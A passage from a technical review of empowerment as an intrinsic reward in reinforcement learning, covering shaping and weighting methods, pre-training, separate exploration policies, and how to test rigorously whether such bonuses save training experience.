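$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

The negative exponents enlarge the repayment to make up for discounting, so the total is zero from the start of the attempt. A more general version, called generalized reward matching, can take back each payment earlier, for instance after one step or ten. When the bonus is the next state's empowerment, taking it back after one step gives

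$$\beta E(s_{t+1}) - \frac{\beta E(s_t)}{\gamma} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\big(\gamma E(s_{t+1})-E(s_t)\big),$$

which is potential-based shaping with empowerment as the potential and a slightly larger weight.

The proof holds only if the bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions, and Forbes and colleagues name empowerment as the main common intrinsic reward that violates this condition. Their objection applies to estimates that change with the agent's later actions, but not to a frozen estimate of $E(s)$, which is a fixed number for each state.

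They tested the conversions with a bonus for rarely visited states in DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was 0.02 divided by the number of visits to the state in the current attempt, and the discount factor was 0.995. The normalized versions first subtract the average bonus. Each entry gives the number of training steps before the agent converged, followed by its average number of moves per attempt.

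| When the program takes the bonus back | Normalized | Not normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Never (plain bonus) | not tested | 2.88 million; 60.5 moves |
| At the end of the attempt | 1.67 million; 51.8 moves | did not converge |
| After ten steps | 1.50 million; 37.1 moves | 1.17 million; 37.6 moves |
| After one step | 2.62 million; 36.3 moves | did not converge |

Without any bonus, the agent did not converge in ten million steps. With the plain bonus, it reached the goal but took over 20 more moves than necessary, the kind of detour described in the previous section. Subtracting the bonus again after ten steps removed most of the detour and sped up learning. The unnormalized one-step version, which is closest to using empowerment as a potential, failed at this weight. At a weight of 0.025, it converged after 5.86 million steps and found the shortest routes of any version. Forbes and colleagues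 suggest that when the bonus is subtracted so soon, the agent may learn that it is worthless before it has helped the agent explore.

These methods did worse in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested them there with *random network distillation*, a novelty bonus that measures how badly one network predicts the output of a fixed random network. The version that subtracts the bonuses at the end of an attempt never earned any task reward. Attempts in this game are long, and the amount subtracted grows exponentially with their length. At $\gamma=0.99$, after 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. Empowerment used directly as a potential avoids this growth, because the last step never subtracts more than $\beta E$. The version that subtracts each bonus one step later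 did better than versions with longer delays, but still earned significantly less than the plain novelty bonus.

The new method changes a bonus only where it would reverse a preference between actions. It keeps separate value estimates for task reward and bonus. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, the method lowers the bonus until the action is also worse with the bonus included. If the action is at least as good for the task, the method raises the bonus until the action is at least as good with the bonus included. Suppose the robot is five moves from the dock at $\gamma=0.99$, and its current policy goes straight there. Waiting one step lowers the task value by 0.0096. The robot can still receive bonuses for waiting, but their total advantage must stay below 0.0096.

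This method does not need the assumption about future actions, so its proof also covers empowerment estimates that depend on those actions. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and an algorithm that converges to a stable policy. In 20 runs in Montezuma's Revenge, a variant that gradually phased in the correction beat the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038). Phasing it in helps because the value estimates are poor early in training. Neither study by Forbes and colleagues tested an empowerment bonus.

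### Letting the weight decay

A simpler remedy is to reduce $\beta$ to zero during training. From then on the agent optimizes only the task reward, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best. The agent still needs enough training time to unlearn habits it picked up from the bonus, and enough task reward to learn from. A robot that has spent the first half of its training in the hall and never found the dock will still not have learned where the dock is when the bonus ends.

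Forbes and colleagues included this method in their Montezuma's Revenge experiment, with a weight that fell linearly to zero at the halfway point. The agent did well at first, but its performance dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. It probably did well early because its weight fell below the fixed weight of 1, which was too large. The researchers' own method also learned faster when they halved its starting weight. A decaying schedule can therefore look helpful because the original weight was too large.

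### Constraining the weight by task performance

A program can also adjust the weight according to how well the agent does the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, require the policy with the bonus to earn as much task reward as the best policy without it. They train two policies, one on the task reward alone and one on

$$(1+\alpha)\,R + r^{\text{int}},$$

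where $r^{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, the multiplier $\alpha$ rises; if it earns more, $\alpha$ falls. Relative to the task reward, the bonus has a weight of $1/(1+\alpha)$. The two policies take turns collecting data, and the program switches between them when the current one stops improving.

Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so the algorithm compares the second policy with a task-only policy. If the task-only policy performs poorly, the constraint is easy to satisfy. Before either policy has found any reward, both score zero, so the constraint has no effect and the bonus can guide the search.

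Chen and colleagues tested their method on 61 Atari games, again using random network distillation to measure novelty. It did as well as an agent with a plain novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus helps, and as well as an agent without one in James Bond, where the bonus hurts. They report consistent improvements across the set. An empowerment bonus would be harder for the multiplier $\alpha$ to offset, because it does not fade as the agent learns. For the robot that starts on open floor next to the dock's entrance, the stalling limit at $\gamma=0.99$ was 0.0044 per bit. With a starting weight of 1 per bit, $\alpha$ would have to rise to about 230 before docking became better than stalling.

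Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, weight the intrinsic bonus differently in each state. A small network chooses a weight between 0.1 and 2, which is then multiplied by a global factor of 0.001. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that the agent collects afterwards, and a penalty keeps the weights near 1. As a result, bonuses become larger in states that tend to precede success.

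Their experiments used curiosity as the bonus, measured as the error in predicting the next state, and covered five grid games with five runs each. In four games the method performed best or close to it and learned more steadily than agents with fixed weights. In two of those, DoorKey and a game with a red and a blue door, nearly all the weights had fallen to their minimum by the end. The method had no clear advantage in the fifth game, a large empty room with a single goal, because almost every attempt returned zero and there was nothing for the bonus to correlate with. Designers would most like help from empowerment when rewards are this rare. The method also has no theoretical guarantee, and a state can precede success without contributing to it.

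### Keeping the bonus out of the task objective

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) keeps intrinsic and task rewards separate instead of adding them. The algorithm makes several copies of a base policy and updates each copy five times towards a different intrinsic reward. It then measures how much task reward each copy earns and works backwards through the five updates to find the change in the base policy that would have made the copies earn more. Copies that earn more task reward have more influence on this change.

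The base policy learns from the task reward, and the intrinsic rewards only determine where the copies search. However, the algorithm delivers a copy that has had its five intrinsic updates, so it can deliver an optimal policy only if one lies within five such updates of some base policy. The search direction is also a biased substitute for the true direction of improvement, which Cho and Tran prove shrinks towards zero as rewards become rarer.

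The experiments tested rewards that drive an agent towards distant parts of its environment, not empowerment. Over ten runs in each of nine environments, the algorithm had the best final performance in seven and tied for best in the other two. The learning curves include the experience needed to derive the intrinsic rewards. In one maze, random intrinsic rewards worked about as well, though less consistently, so part of the benefit may come from trying several directions at once. Empowerment over the robot's position would supply only one direction, towards the hall. A designer could get more directions by measuring empowerment over several objects.

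### Estimating empowerment from recordings

Garg and colleagues keep a direct empowerment bonus but change what it rewards. They estimate empowerment from recordings, which show only what some unknown policy did, while empowerment depends on what the best set of skills could do. Their procedure is:

1. Set up 50 skills, each a way of choosing actions, and have a network learn where each skill would lead. For skill $z$, the probability $p^z$ of finding the agent in state $s^+$ at a randomly chosen later time satisfies
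$$p^z(s^+\mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(s^+=s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^z(s^+\mid s')\big],$$
where $\mathbf{1}(s^+=s)$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. Like a value function, this can be learned from single recorded steps, so the program never has to run the skill.
2. Adjust the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, with a small penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Steps 1 and 2 run together for a million updates.
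3. For each skill, sample likely future states and compare their probability under that skill with their average probability under all 50:
$$\hat E(s)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_z \mathbb{E}_{s^+\sim p^z}\left[\log\frac{p^z(s^+\mid s)}{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{z'}p^{z'}(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$
4. Freeze the networks and use $\hat E(s)$ as the empowerment of any state.

Garg and colleagues add a little noise to the skills' actions so that outcomes close together overlap. Without the noise, in a deterministic environment, two skills that end up a millimeter apart would count as perfectly distinguishable, and nearly every state would have the maximum empowerment.

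The true empowerment of these environments is unknown, so Garg and colleagues could only check whether the maps looked plausible. Estimated empowerment was highest at the junctions of a maze and around the ball in a soccer task, and it dropped sharply at the entrance of a teleporter with random exits. The penalty in step 2 has to suit the recordings. In one set of soccer recordings, nearly every robot near the ball was dribbling it. With a penalty ten times as large, all the skills reproduced the dribbling, and the map showed low empowerment where the ball was.

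### Crediting an attempt for its highest empowerment

Consider two attempts that pass through states with the following empowerment values.

| Attempt | Empowerment at each step | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the hall and finishes | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Reaches the hall and stays | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 3 |

A plain bonus favors the second attempt by $4\beta$, and the gap grows the longer that attempt lasts. Garg and colleagues train their predictor $B(s,a)$ on the maximum, so both attempts receive the same credit and only the task score separates them. This removes the reward for staying but still rewards detours. If the shortest route to the dock runs entirely through corridors, an attempt that visits the hall first still has the higher maximum. Unlike shaping, the method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so it relies on the weight decaying to zero.

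The predictor can also credit the wrong action, because its only inputs are the current state and action, while its training target depends on the whole attempt. Suppose that, among attempts in which the robot moves from a certain corridor cell towards the dock, half came from the hall and half began in the corridor and never visited the hall. The highest empowerment reached is 2.32 bits in the first group and 1.58 in the second, so the predictor learns the average, 1.95. Attempts that turn back from this cell towards the hall all reach 2.32. A robot that has just crossed the hall therefore receives a larger bonus for turning around than for going on, although returning would not raise its maximum. To avoid this, both the predictor and the policy would need the highest empowerment so far as an input. The predictor's inputs also omit the goal, so its predictions are the same wherever the goal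 is.

The nine combinations of task and recorded data came from OGBench, a collection of simulated environments. Each attempt started from the same state, with a goal drawn at random from a fixed set and no reward until the agent reached it. The baseline agent learned to judge whether a goal lay ahead on the same route. Half of each batch it trained on came from the recorded data.

| Task | Goals | Time limit | Recordings with a gain | Recordings with similar results |
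|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 25 | 1,000 steps | long routes; short segments | random wandering |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | 1,000 steps | short segments | long routes |
| Four-legged robot pushing a ball | 8 | 500 steps | none | long routes; short segments |
| Arm moving a cube | 30 | 200 steps | purposeful play; noisy actions | none |

The soccer task showed no gain even though the estimator correctly identified the ball. The robot has to reach the ball in every successful attempt, but once the robot is there, the bonus no longer differs between actions. This may be why the bonus didn't help with the pushing. Of the three weights Garg and colleagues tried, 10 was best for six combinations and 30 for three.

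Reducing the weight to zero halfway through training worked better here than keeping it constant, the opposite of what happened in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge depended on the novelty bonus to keep finding reward. But the OGBench agent can learn which states lead to which others from any experience, including the recordings, so it still has plenty to learn from without the bonus.

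### Training on empowerment first

Schneider and colleagues pre-train their agents on empowerment alone, then train them on the task reward alone. Because the second stage doesn't include empowerment, its best policy is the best policy for the task. The first stage only sets the starting point for the second.

Starting from a policy pre-trained on empowerment can still slow an agent down. If the pre-trained robot stays put in the hall with probability 0.99 at each step, it takes 100 steps on average to move. The pre-trained value estimates may also be far too large for the task. At $\gamma=0.99$, standing on open floor has a value of 232 bits of accumulated empowerment, while no state in the docking task has a value above 1.

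Schneider and colleagues tested pre-training in a grid world with several algorithms, including two simple ones, REINFORCE and actor-critic. REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly from the returns of whole attempts, and actor-critic also learns a value function. The researchers trained these two on every possible goal cell separately, which took 835 runs for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Task stage | Effect of pre-training |
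|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One fixed goal per run | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | One fixed goal per run | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | Random goals, shown in images | Faster learning and better final performance |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | Random goals, shown in images | No clear improvement |

Schneider and colleagues describe the differences for both DQN and PPO as comparatively minor, so DQN improved only slightly. They suspect that pre-training makes learning less erratic, which would help least with algorithms that already have other ways to stabilize it. However, adding a stabilizing method to REINFORCE did not reduce the benefit of pre-training. The tasks also differed between algorithms, which confounds the comparison. The simple algorithms received the robot's position directly and pursued one goal at a time, while DQN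 and PPO had to interpret images and handle changing goals. With PPO, keeping only the pre-trained policy and discarding the value function made little difference.

Pre-training also helped REINFORCE in a version of the grid where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. In both versions, Schneider and colleagues computed empowerment from the known rules of the grid.

### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

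A designer can also give each signal its own policy instead of separating the signals in time. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this design for agents that practice on many related tasks and then have only a few attempts at a new one. An exploration policy collects information in the first attempts, and a task policy uses it in the last. Both learn from the same stored experience and share a network that infers the current task. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, so the exploration reward gives it no incentive to stall.

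Zhang and colleagues call their exploration reward empowerment-driven, but it is based on the mutual information between the agent's experience and the identity of the task, whereas empowerment uses the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states. It would reward the robot for looking into the corridors to find out which one contains the dock, rather than for standing where many moves are possible. One network predicts the next state and reward from the agent's experience so far, and a second makes the same prediction but is also given the task's identity. The reward is the difference between their errors. In a test area with random sensor noise, both networks had large errors, but the difference was close to zero and the agent did not linger there.

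The exploration policy also receives a weighted share of the task reward because Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better. The full method clearly outperformed earlier ones on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. These results support using two policies, but they are not evidence about empowerment as a measure of control.

A designer could use the same arrangement with an actual empowerment bonus for the exploration policy. The bonus would not change the task policy's objective, but it might make the shared data less useful. If the exploration policy settles in the hall, it adds thousands of steps of standing still to that data and no examples of docking. The task policy would then have to find the dock through its own attempts, or the designer would have to limit how long the exploration policy stays in one place.

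## Testing whether empowerment has saved training experience

Empowerment has saved training experience only if the agent reaches a given level of task performance in fewer steps with it than without it, counting any steps used to estimate empowerment. Many of the gains described so far come from a few training runs, or from a bonus weight that the researchers chose after comparing results, so a designer needs a stricter test before relying on them.

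### A test procedure

1. Before training, fix the task, the performance threshold, the number of training steps and the number of runs.
2. Try the same number of settings for every method. If the bonus gets three weights, the agent without it could get three learning rates.
3. Choose one setting for each method and train it again with fresh random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices.
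4. At regular intervals, pause learning and run test attempts that record the task reward alone.
5. For each run, record how many steps it took to reach the threshold and how well the agent performed at the end.
6. Add the steps and computation that went into estimating empowerment, pre-training and tuning.
7. Report the difference between methods with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

Scores on the test attempts have to exclude the empowerment bonus, or a stalling agent could appear successful. They should also exclude the discount factor if the task itself has none. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats such a discount as an internal setting of the algorithm.

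Comparing how many steps it takes to reach a threshold can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing final performance. Suppose a robot with the empowerment bonus docks in 50% of attempts after 200,000 steps but never exceeds 80%, while a robot without it needs 300,000 steps to reach 50% and later reaches 95%. The bonus saves a third of the experience needed to reach a 50% threshold, but the robot with the bonus never reaches a 90% threshold.

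Runs that never reach the threshold have to stay in the results, but the average then depends on how many frames are assigned to them. Massari and colleagues assigned ten million frames to each failed run. If three of ten runs fail, doubling that number would raise the average by three million frames without any change in the agents' behavior. The share of successful runs doesn't depend on the assigned number, and neither does the median number of steps as long as more than half of the runs succeed.

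Counting attempts instead of steps can also mislead. Patterson and colleagues describe an agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first attempt and another that finds the goal in 100. If the first agent does well on its second attempt, it appears to have learned quickly, though it has used far more experience than the other agent. Rasheed and colleagues measured their savings of 17% to 29% with tools in attempts, so the savings in steps could be larger or smaller.

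Time limits also matter. In the original mountain car task, agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first attempt. A later version ends attempts after 200 steps, and Patterson and colleagues found that a neural-network agent learned much better with such short limits. When a robot with an empowerment bonus stalls in the hall, a short limit also returns it to the start, which hides part of the time it would otherwise lose.

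### Counting the experience behind the estimate

Suppose preparing the empowerment signal takes $P$ steps and the result serves $K$ tasks. If the agent needs $N_0$ steps per task without empowerment and $N_E$ with it, the saving per task is

$$N_0 - N_E - \frac{P}{K}.$$

For their two simple algorithms, Schneider and colleagues used 16 million steps of pre-training and then up to 16 million on each goal. With only one goal, pre-training could not have saved experience within that limit, because it used as many steps as the whole task stage. But their 835 runs with five seeds correspond to 167 goals. If one pre-trained agent is used for all 167, pre-training adds about 96,000 steps per goal and saves experience overall if it shortens task training by more than that on average.

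For DQN and PPO, pre-training took 1 million steps and the task stage took 1.25 million. Pre-training would have to shorten the task stage by 80% to break even, and the gains with these algorithms were small or unclear. All of these counts leave out the experience needed to learn the rules of the grid, because the researchers supplied those rules.

Garg and colleagues trained their estimator on existing recordings, so it needed no extra steps in the environment, but training it took extra computation. The estimator was updated a million times. The agent doing the task made one update per step with the same batch size, so it would make as many updates in a million steps of training. To evaluate a single state, the estimator also samples 64 possible futures for each of its 50 skills, or 3,200 in total.

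The algorithms of Leibfried and colleagues likewise learn from experience the agent already has, but their additional networks require extra computation. If computation is the main constraint, a fair comparison would give the baseline enough extra updates at each step to use the same amount of computation.

Tuning the weight of an empowerment bonus can take more training steps than the bonus saves. If the bonus halves the number of steps needed, but the designer has to try three weights on the real robot to find a good one, the three runs together use 1.5 times as many steps as one run without the bonus.

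### What each control rules out

If the agent with empowerment learns faster, a designer still needs to know whether empowerment was the reason. Each of the following comparisons rules out one other explanation.

| Comparison agent | What it keeps | Explanation it rules out if empowerment still does better |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent with $\beta = 0$ | Algorithm, recordings and other settings | The algorithm or the recordings caused the gain |
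| Entropy bonus | A reward for varied actions | More random behavior would have been enough |
| Novelty bonus | A reward for visiting unfamiliar states | Any encouragement to explore would have been enough |
| Shuffled empowerment | The same bonus values, assigned to the wrong states | The size or spread of the bonus caused the gain |

To build the shuffled version for the robot, the program randomly reassigns the empowerment values among the cells once and keeps that assignment for the whole run. A dead end may now carry a bonus of 2.32 bits and a cell in the hall only 1 bit. The assignment has to stay fixed because redrawing the values at every step would give all cells the same average bonus, and the control would then test only a constant with noise added.

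Shuffling also removes the gradual rise in empowerment that can lead the robot towards the hall. A mirror image of the empowerment map is a useful second control because it keeps most of these slopes but puts them in the wrong places. In a continuous environment, the designer can group similar states and swap the groups' average values. For pre-training, the designer can train the agent on the shuffled map first to see whether practice at reaching arbitrary places would have helped just as much.

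Leibfried and colleagues included soft actor-critic (SAC) as a control for entropy, and Garg and colleagues included random network distillation as a control for novelty. Neither study tested shuffled empowerment as a control, nor did Schneider and colleagues. Shuffled empowerment is worth testing because random intrinsic rewards worked about as well as designed ones in one of Cho and Tran's mazes.

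A control is only informative if it has suitable settings. Patterson and colleagues tested a standard DQN on a simulated lunar lander using settings tuned for another environment, and a simple new algorithm appeared to be much better. Retuning DQN for the lander improved it greatly. They recommend testing a new method on tasks where the baseline's designers have shown that the baseline works well. The MuJoCo tasks meet this condition for SAC, although Leibfried and colleagues changed SAC's reward scale.

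### How the main studies report their results

| | Leibfried and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 10 | 5 | 5 for the simple algorithms, 6 for DQN and PPO |
| Performance shown | Best return so far, and raw return separately | Smoothed success rate | Average return in regular tests |
| Bonus weight | One choice for all tasks, after trials on two of them | Best of three for each task and set of recordings | No weight, because the stages are separate |
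| Fresh seeds after tuning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The best return so far can only rise, so it favors algorithms with unsteady performance. Suppose two algorithms both average 50 points, but one has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 1. After ten independent measurements, their best results will average about 57.7 and 51.5. Leibfried and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over 100 attempts before taking the maximum, and they treat all algorithms the same way, but their raw returns are still better evidence of final performance.

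The choice matters most when studies use different measures. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, re-examined two Atari algorithms, DER and CURL. CURL's published score was higher than DER's, but the procedure used to calculate it involved taking a maximum. Under the same procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

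Leibfried et al. and Garg et al. shade one standard error around each curve. Patterson et al. advise against this because such a band is a confidence interval with a low confidence level. If two methods have five runs each and equal spread, bands that barely separate correspond to a p-value of about 0.2. A gap that looks clear on the graph can therefore easily be due to chance.

### How choosing the best weight inflates a result

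Suppose three bonus weights are equally good, each gets five runs, and success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of five runs then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{5} = 4.5$ points. The highest of three such averages lies 0.846 standard errors above the true value on average, assuming normally distributed results:

$$0.846 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

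A designer who reports the best weight therefore adds about 3.8 points by chance. Even if the bonus has no effect, its best weight will beat a baseline with a single setting three times out of four. Testing on more tasks does not remove this excess if the designer picks the best weight for each task, because the average still contains the 3.8 points. The excess would rise to 6.9 points with ten equally good weights and fall to 1.5 with three weights and 30 runs each.

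This calculation does not show that any published result is too high. The excess shrinks when one weight really is better than the others, as 10 seemed to be in one of Garg and colleagues' two cube comparisons. Garg and colleagues also tried three weights for the novelty bonus, so trying several weights could give empowerment an advantage over the plain baseline but not over novelty. For Leibfried and colleagues, choosing among weights could have raised the results only on the two tasks they used for initial trials.

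Testing on fresh seeds removes the excess, because the new runs did not affect the choice. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on separate ones. It also warns against comparing a new method's results on its tuning seeds with a baseline's results on test seeds.

The second round of training does not correct a poor choice of setting. If the wrong weight looked best by chance, the average over many new runs will be accurate for that weight but will underestimate the method. To account for this uncertainty, Patterson and colleagues resample the original runs for each setting, pick the best setting from the resampled data, and repeat this many times. The spread of the winning scores shows how much the result depends on which setting was picked.

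### How many runs are enough

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small experiments rank algorithms wrongly. To get a reliable ranking, they ran four algorithms in six simple environments, 250 times with each hyperparameter setting. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the ranking was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers with three runs, 31% with ten, 22% with 30 and 1% with 100. For balancing a pole on a cart, it was wrong in 7% with three runs and none with ten.

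One reason is that many agents either learn a task or fail completely. In one test with the pole, about 70% of DQN runs had returns near 20 and the other 30% had returns near 250. An experiment with five such runs has a 17% chance of containing no successes. Tasks with sparse rewards can produce the same split. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, three of ten robot arms learned to lift the object reliably.

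If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, a 95% interval for the difference between two methods extends about 15 points either way with five runs each, and about 5 points with 30. Fewer runs can be enough if the designer combines several tasks. Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs within each task, recompute the combined score many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They recommend combining scores with the *interquartile mean*, the average score of the middle half of all runs, which requires fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

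However, the interquartile mean can hide stalling. If an agent stalls in a fifth of its runs, those runs all fall in the bottom quarter, which the calculation leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which would reveal the stalled runs.

A designer who plans to use the bonus on new tasks should also test a single weight across all the tasks. In their benchmark, Patterson and colleagues try each setting a few times in every environment and convert each score into the percentage of all runs that did worse. They choose the setting with the highest average and run it again, for example 100 times per environment. One algorithm looked reliable when tuned separately for each environment, but with a single setting it did worse than random behavior in two of the six environments.

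### Finding the cause of a pattern

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster early learning, same final performance | Empowerment guides the agent until it finds the task reward | Add all preparation steps, then compare with shuffled empowerment |
| Faster early learning, lower final performance | The bonus still competes with the task reward | Continue from a saved copy of the agent with $\beta = 0$ |
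| High bonus, low task return | Stalling | Start some attempts one move from the goal, then lower $\beta$ |
| Gain vanishes against a stronger learner | Empowerment made up for a weakness of the simpler algorithm, such as erratic updates | Add empowerment to the stronger learner on the same task, then try sparser rewards |
| Gain vanishes with fresh seeds | The chosen weight was lucky | Fix one weight in advance and train with more seeds |
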